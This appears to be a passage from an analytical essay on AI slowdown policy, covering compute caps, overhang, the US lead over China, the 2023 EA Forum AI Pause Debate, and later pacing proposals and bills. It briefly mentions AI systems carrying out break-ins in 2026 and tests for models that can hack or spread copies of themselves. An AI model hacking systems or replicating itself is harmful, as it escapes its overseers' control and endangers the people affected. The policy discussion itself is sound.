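Growth in supply has slowed too. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a cap that doubled every year would barely slow labs. After three years, they would be using 8 times their starting compute instead of 15.6 times, a delay of about nine months. Catching up fully in the fourth year would take a fivefold increase.

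So a rebound from compute alone looks less frightening than it did in 2023, and training methods are now the larger worry. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained further with reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

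*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation much like the catch-up model. It says that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research, and took advantage of a compute overhang. It presents this as the "null hypothesis to beat" and doesn't claim that it is definitely true. If it is, a lab that stalled for two years caught up a great deal in months, which is more than Stein-Perlman's feedback loops would suggest. But OpenAI kept improving its models by other means, earning money, and hiring during those years, so the episode resembles a cap on pretraining alone much more than a halt to frontier development.

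More compute may not be the main cause of the speed-up in AI research. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the speed-up comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, labs could keep making progress under a compute cap.

Stein-Perlman considered whether labs that couldn't scale up would work harder on algorithms. He thought this sounded "very false", because labs would already have made any easy improvements. But he told a commenter that contrary opinions from people at major labs would change his mind, and Anthropic has since expressed one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports the company's worries that, under a limit on pretraining, labs would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the wait to find better ways to train.

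OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this limit. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Unlike a compute cap, this would catch gains in pretraining efficiency, and each limit would lift when labs met that condition rather than on a set date. But loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. This favors Stein-Perlman's first choice, testing the trained system itself, if somebody can devise good enough tests.

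### Would strict US rules hand the lead to others?

Shah's other objection to slowing AI was that restrictions tend to fall on careful developers. Public pressure might lead to compute limits that apply to companies that say they are building human-level AI, many of which have safety teams, but not to companies that say they are only making powerful tools. Restrictions could also slow more careful countries while leaving less careful ones unaffected.

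In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, Stein-Perlman (2023) splits that problem into how much a rule would slow American labs relative to foreign ones and how bad that would be. The post often uses "China" to mean any foreign country, including Canada when the question is whether labs could move.

Whether a national rule slows AI labs depends on what it requires. Reporting incidents or clarifying liability needn't slow anyone. If leading labs already do what a rule demands, it won't slow them either, but it won't make them much safer. Whether the rule would backfire also depends on whether other countries would follow it or the US could enforce it abroad, and on how much Chinese labs learn from American ones. Stein-Perlman thought it very unlikely that China would follow voluntarily. When a commenter warned that China would steal American AI, he answered that it largely didn't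 need to, because some labs published their research and shared their models.

For the second part, Stein-Perlman asks how far behind China is, how well the US and its allies can deny it compute, and how committed China would be to frontier AI with the compute it had. Leading American labs seemed to him a lot safer than leading Chinese ones. He cared less about who controlled powerful AI than about whether it was safe. He also asks whether the US would drop its own rule if it saw its lead shrink, which would turn displacement into a rebound.

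He asked readers for help with two of these questions that seemed particularly important to him: whether US rules could apply abroad and whether labs could effectively move. A commenter replied that a lab needs very large data centers, and that geography and cost limit where companies can build them. Canada and Mexico might be good places, but the commenter thought Canada was somewhat likely to follow a reasonable US law. But Belrose argues that researchers could stay at home and use hardware in another country over the internet. If so, keeping labs from moving would mostly require controlling remote access to chips.

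Stein-Perlman guessed that the US should take safety measures that don't affect speed, slow foreign progress, and avoid slowing leading labs much. To slow foreign progress, he suggested export controls, security standards, and limits on publishing research and sharing trained models. He would change his mind if foreign labs turned out to be further behind than he believed, or leading labs less safe relative to others.

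A week later he rated strong US regulation "good", meaning oversight of large training runs with a compute ceiling, tests that could stop a run, or both. Such rules would very likely slow leading labs. But the verdict in *How to think about slowing AI* includes a large proviso that a rule would "likely have been net-negative" if labs beyond its reach came to lead. A footnote lists how this could happen: few countries join, labs move to those that don't, export controls fail, or powerful AI is so far off that outsiders have time to catch up. The two posts are consistent if "good" assumes that most of these problems are under control, but the rating is too generous for a law that the US passes alone.

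### China's position in 2026

In "Foundations," Stein-Perlman expected the West to stay ahead of China in AI for at least a decade. More than three years later it is still ahead, but not by much. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose trained weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in October. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer.

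If a strict rule halved the speed of American labs and Chinese labs kept their pace, a three-month American lead would be gone in six months. But Chinese labs might slow down too, since part of their progress comes from learning what American labs have already done. Belrose also assumes that countries outside a pause would progress somewhat more slowly.

Chinese labs would also need chips. One of China's largest AI data centers, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. A lab with little compute can follow closely by copying methods that others have discovered. Leading takes more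 compute, because the leader also has to run the experiments that fail. China would therefore probably catch up with a slowed America quite soon but find it harder to take the lead, at least while export controls hold and its labs can't rent large amounts of compute abroad.

Stein-Perlman's guess holds up fairly well against this. Foreign labs are not clearly further behind than he thought, so the first thing that would have changed his mind has not happened. The compute shortage is also a reason to keep slowing foreign progress by the means he named. The evidence gives weaker support to a flat rule against slowing leading labs. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, as the AI Futures Project now expects, a short slowdown at the right moment leaves others little time to build the data centers they lack. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US move from pacing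 its own labs to international pacing if feasible, and the earlier the better.

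## What part did the sequence play in the debates about pausing AI?

In August 2023 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, weren't campaigning for an indefinite pause on making AI more capable. Stein-Perlman answered that the reasons were messy and practical. He agreed that most of them would press a magic button that slowed dangerous AI, but said a real campaign might win only a slowdown that left out some countries, ended too early, was easy to evade, or mainly held back the careful labs or the leading ones. He thought such a slowdown would probably do more harm than good, and referred to "Foundations" for the reasons.

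The user replied that this sounded like a demand for a perfect strategy or none, when a modest success could be scaled up. Stein-Perlman partly conceded the point, saying he was "relatively excited" about early successes that might lead to global monitoring of compute and oversight of training runs, perhaps with a compute cap. But he feared that most partial pauses wouldn't lead to such measures. So the two disagreed mostly about which early steps would make better ones possible later, and neither had much evidence.

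In the same thread, someone the user thanked as "Ben" called the sequence the best collection of resources he knew of on slowing AI. This was probably Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who soon afterwards organized a debate on the subject. West (2023) announced the debate on 8 September in *Debate series* and pointed readers to a sequence that "links to some relevant work". He doesn't name the sequence, but the most likely candidate is *Slowing AI*, which opens with a reading list.

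### AI Pause Debate Week

Eleven people agreed to take part in the debate, and Stein-Perlman wrote "How to think about slowing AI" for it. None of the participants defended the six-month halt that the March letter had asked for. In *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate, Scott Alexander (2023) calls the letter a compromise that nobody really supported, even though many participants had signed it.

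The participants didn't agree on what a pause was. Stein-Perlman had expected this, and told readers of West's announcement that an undefined "pause" most likely meant a policy of stopping training runs above some amount of compute. David Manheim, another participant, said afterwards that the misleading terms had surprised him most. He thought many opponents were arguing against something that supporters had not proposed.

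The table gives the main positions, with the scores and comment counts from the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page.

| Author | Position | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holly Elmore, pause advocate | Take the case for a pause to the public | 263 | 58 |
| Nora Belrose, EleutherAI | No pause | 141 | 167 |
| Thomas Larsen, Center for AI Policy | A pause through government regulation | 121 | 15 |
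| Anonymous researcher at a major lab | Pause when certain conditions are met | 100 | 42 |
| Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI | Against most pauses, open to licensing | 90 | 73 |
| Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts | Slow late, and together | 74 | 9 |
| Rob Bensinger, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A long international halt | 74 | 11 |
| David Manheim, ALTER | An international halt on large runs | 73 | 10 |
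| Quintin Pope, Oregon State University | Keep AI from concentrating power | 53 | 16 |

Manheim wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. It would approve small models with little scrutiny and test frontier models for signs of danger, such as an ability to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander groups Larsen's proposals with Manheim's. Stein-Perlman had little objection to either man's goal, since he rated strong regulation "good" and a strong global treaty "great", but he worried about what would happen if those goals were only partly achieved. Manheim answered that most treaties do some good even when they don't achieve exactly what their drafters wanted, and he cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and on human cloning.

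Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* argues for a long pause because "we are radically unprepared on a technical level for smarter-than-human AI", and because there will be very little time to prepare once it exists. If he is right, a few extra months of crunch time won't be enough, and labs shouldn't save their lead for it. Stein-Perlman could answer that the early years are worth less because researchers don't yet have the systems they need to study. But that counts against a long halt only if those systems make the problem much easier.

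The anonymous researcher's view was closer to his, since both wanted labs to keep going for now and stop later. A commenter on West's announcement argued that this differs from an immediate pause only in timing, because a model that fails a safety test has to trigger a pause anyway. He compared waiting to walking toward an abyss in thick mist and planning to halt at the last moment. Stopping takes time, he argued, because a lab with thousands of staff has to halt its work and keep its models from leaking, governments have to negotiate, and the public has to come to support a pause. Another commenter replied that each round of tests thins the mist, and that alarming results could persuade skeptics like himself.

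The objection applies to Stein-Perlman's plan too. OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026 is somewhat reassuring about the first part, since it showed that a large lab can stop important training runs within weeks. But OpenAI's closest rival carried on, so the halt is not reassuring about the rest.

Belrose agreed with Stein-Perlman that alignment researchers needed advanced models to experiment on, but she drew the opposite conclusion from this. She thought theorizing without such models had led to dead ends. Besides making her overhang argument, she expected a pause to drive the least careful researchers abroad and to make safety research wait for government approval. Stein-Perlman rated a global pause "great" if people could bring one about, but Belrose opposed even that, because the government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

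Two other participants raised problems that his short post doesn't address. Matthew Barnett doubted that anyone could control how long a pause lasted, citing the supposedly temporary moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became permanent. A carefully timed halt could likewise drag on until it collapsed, or until only harsh international pressure kept it going.

Pope thought the greatest danger was that AI would concentrate power in a few companies or dictators, and he favored rules that helped small labs catch up. Stein-Perlman wanted there to be few leading labs so that they could coordinate. The two can therefore disagree about whether the same measure has succeeded, and facts about training compute won't resolve that disagreement.

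### Alexander's "surgical pause"

Alexander sorted the proposals into a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause. The surgical pause is essentially Stein-Perlman's idea under another name. It comes just before dangerous AI, when alignment researchers have advanced models to work with, and ends before the leaders lose their lead. In Alexander's example, the West is about to develop dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for just under two years.

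Alexander writes that Stein-Perlman "made some good points" in the comments on Belrose's post about what makes pauses better or worse, and that he tried to include them in this part of his summary. This is Stein-Perlman's best-documented influence on the debate, but Alexander credits the comments, not the sequence. He also praises an unnamed LessWrong post on the strategy, which may be one of Stein-Perlman's.

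Stein-Perlman's own rule for ending such a pause is subtler. Ideally, he wrote, the leading labs would slow down until waiting any longer was as risky as going ahead. With a two-year lead, they could wait at most two years, but they might do better to end the pause sooner, for example if a war seemed likely or a rival were about to steal the model. His rule requires labs to estimate two risks that nobody can measure well, while Alexander's requires them only to know how far behind China is, which is also hard.

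After the debate, Stein-Perlman explained his concern about China in an email, which Alexander printed at the end of his summary. He mostly wanted the leading labs to be on friendly terms so that they could avoid racing near the end, and he thought this more likely if there were few of them and all were in the West, ideally in the United States. He was less concerned that China had worse values or that its labs were less safe. In his September post on American regulation, however, the greater safety of American labs had been one of the main considerations.

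The email also describes one way a pause could go wrong. Some people hope that a limit on compute will last until powerful AI exists, with the final progress coming from better algorithms or small permitted increases in compute. Labs would then never use up the overhang. But such a pause is safe only if later governments keep the limit in place. If the United States saw China catching up and lifted it early, labs could use up the overhang after all, at a bad time.

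### The argument over going to the public

Elmore, the most popular writer in the debate, thought campaigners for a pause should take their case to the public. Effective altruists were used to working with companies and regulators, and were much less confident about protests and advertisements. But as Alexander summarizes her case, the public in most Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it, so democracy worked in the campaigners' favor. She had already led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco.

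The sequence contains two doubts about advocacy. It may convince people that AI is powerful without convincing them that it is dangerous, which would attract money and talent to AI. It may also damage the AI safety community's goodwill at the labs, whose staff would have to carry out any voluntary slowdown. Stein-Perlman didn't doubt that the public was sympathetic, and had written a LessWrong post called *The public supports regulating AI for safety*. The post scored 114 points on *Slowing Down AI*, more than twice as many as "Foundations".

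The participants also saw different benefits in demanding a pause. One commenter on West's announcement complained that most of the writers treated a pause as a way to slow a technical process, when asking for one also signals that a person takes the danger seriously. It is hard to tell the public that AI might kill everyone and then not ask anyone to stop building it. Another commenter thought a campaign could have most of its effect by making reckless development shameful, whether or not any law followed. Stein-Perlman's four variables do not cover this, although the longer list in "Foundations" includes public attitudes.

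A veteran of the animal welfare movement argued the opposite in the August thread, saying that in their experience many of the tangible gains for farmed animals came from groups that made modest demands. Those demands won broad support and companies could agree to them, though a few bolder groups may have helped too.

Some of what has happened since supports Elmore. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, reports a poll in which voters want the next American president to back an AI slowdown. Over 1,000 employees of frontier companies also signed the August 2026 letter on pacing AI, so the feared loss of goodwill has not stopped lab staff from supporting restraint. But this is weak evidence that the protests themselves helped. The public was already worried in 2023, and the break-ins by AI systems in 2026 probably did more to change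 minds at the labs than any campaign. Stein-Perlman's first doubt remains hard to test, because investment in AI has soared for many reasons unrelated to pause campaigns.

### How widely people read the sequence

The sequence does not seem to have drawn very wide attention, judging by the forums where Stein-Perlman published it. On LessWrong, *Slowing Down AI* lists the "Reading list" at 45 points with three comments, and Grace's essay at 551 points with 182 comments. The EA Forum's editors also curated Grace's essay, meaning they picked it out for readers. During Debate Week, Stein-Perlman's contribution got 74 points and nine comments. His plain link to the March letter had scored much higher, with 220 points on the EA Forum.

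Scores measure how many forum users liked a post, but a short, dry text can still be useful to the few people who write policy. Stein-Perlman hoped for that kind of use and wanted "Foundations" to inform other people's analysis. The known cases are the August thread, West's probable link, and Alexander's treatment of the comments. They show that in the autumn of 2023 he helped move some people from debating whether AI should pause to debating which pause and when. They don't show that later proposals came from his posts, even where the reasoning is the same, because others independently concluded that a late pause would be valuable.

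### Three later proposals by his criteria

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger works, have since drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Aaron Scher had also posted during the 2023 debate, and Bensinger and Larsen commented on the draft. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published "How to pace the US frontier", a set of rules the US government could impose alone. Neither text cites *Slowing AI* in making its case. The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest of the three serious frontier AI bills.

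| | Who must comply | What ends or loosens the limits | Effect on lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The US, China and as many other states as possible | Years of proven success in alignment, among other conditions | The US gives up its lead |
| AI Futures Project | US companies | Measurements of capability or risk, or China getting too close | The US spends at most about a year of it |
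| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models under US law | The regulator's decision | US labs lose some if foreign labs keep their pace |

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Stein-Perlman's illustrative ceiling on training runs would have been 800 times as high as the draft's by 2026.

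It also covers research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would do as much as one of 3⁵ × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP does now. A compute cap without limits on research would therefore allow more capable models over time. Restricting research addresses this weakness in Stein-Perlman's cap, but it would require policing what thousands of scientists work on.

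Scher and colleagues reject waiting for crunch time. They argue that nobody can predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training, so they would rather stop too early. By Stein-Perlman's criteria, an early stop is acceptable here because it binds everyone, so nobody loses their lead over the others. He still feared that a treaty might collapse. The draft treaty is vulnerable to this because it leaves existing chips in use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke out of it might need little time to build a dangerous model. Destroying the chips could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but they judged the more permissive version easier to agree to.

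The AI Futures Project's rules are closer to a surgical pause. The simplest is a temporary halt that requires companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. A longer-lasting version would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety research, and 5% for making models more capable. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start roughly when a company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI, but its members disagree about whether to start sooner.

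They have also noticed that fixing the share of compute adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, a flaw Stein-Perlman would recognize. They want that time later, when it is worth more, which is one reason they would ultimately prefer limits based on assessed risk.

How long the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on how fast Chinese labs could progress without American models to learn from. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. Under the plan, the United States would speed up again if China got too close. That makes the plan less risky for Washington,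 but it would also end the slowdown early, which Stein-Perlman warned about in his email. The danger is smaller if the rules already let companies do a little training than if they impose a complete halt.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as compute. Hashim and colleagues write that the Center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Of the three proposals, this one is closest to what Stein-Perlman called strong US regulation, and it has the same condition, that labs it doesn't cover must not take the lead.

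The bill's worst problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so a law passed in January 2027 would take full effect in July 2028. When the AI Futures Project published its rules, its members' median dates for AI that fully automates coding ranged from 2027 to 2030, and the group has since shortened its forecasts. If the earlier dates are right, much of crunch time could be over before the law takes full effect. The commerce secretary could, however, order emergency halts almost immediately. Stein-Perlman rated a short American moratorium "bad" unless it led into a strong regime, which a halt under this bill could do if it lasted long enough.
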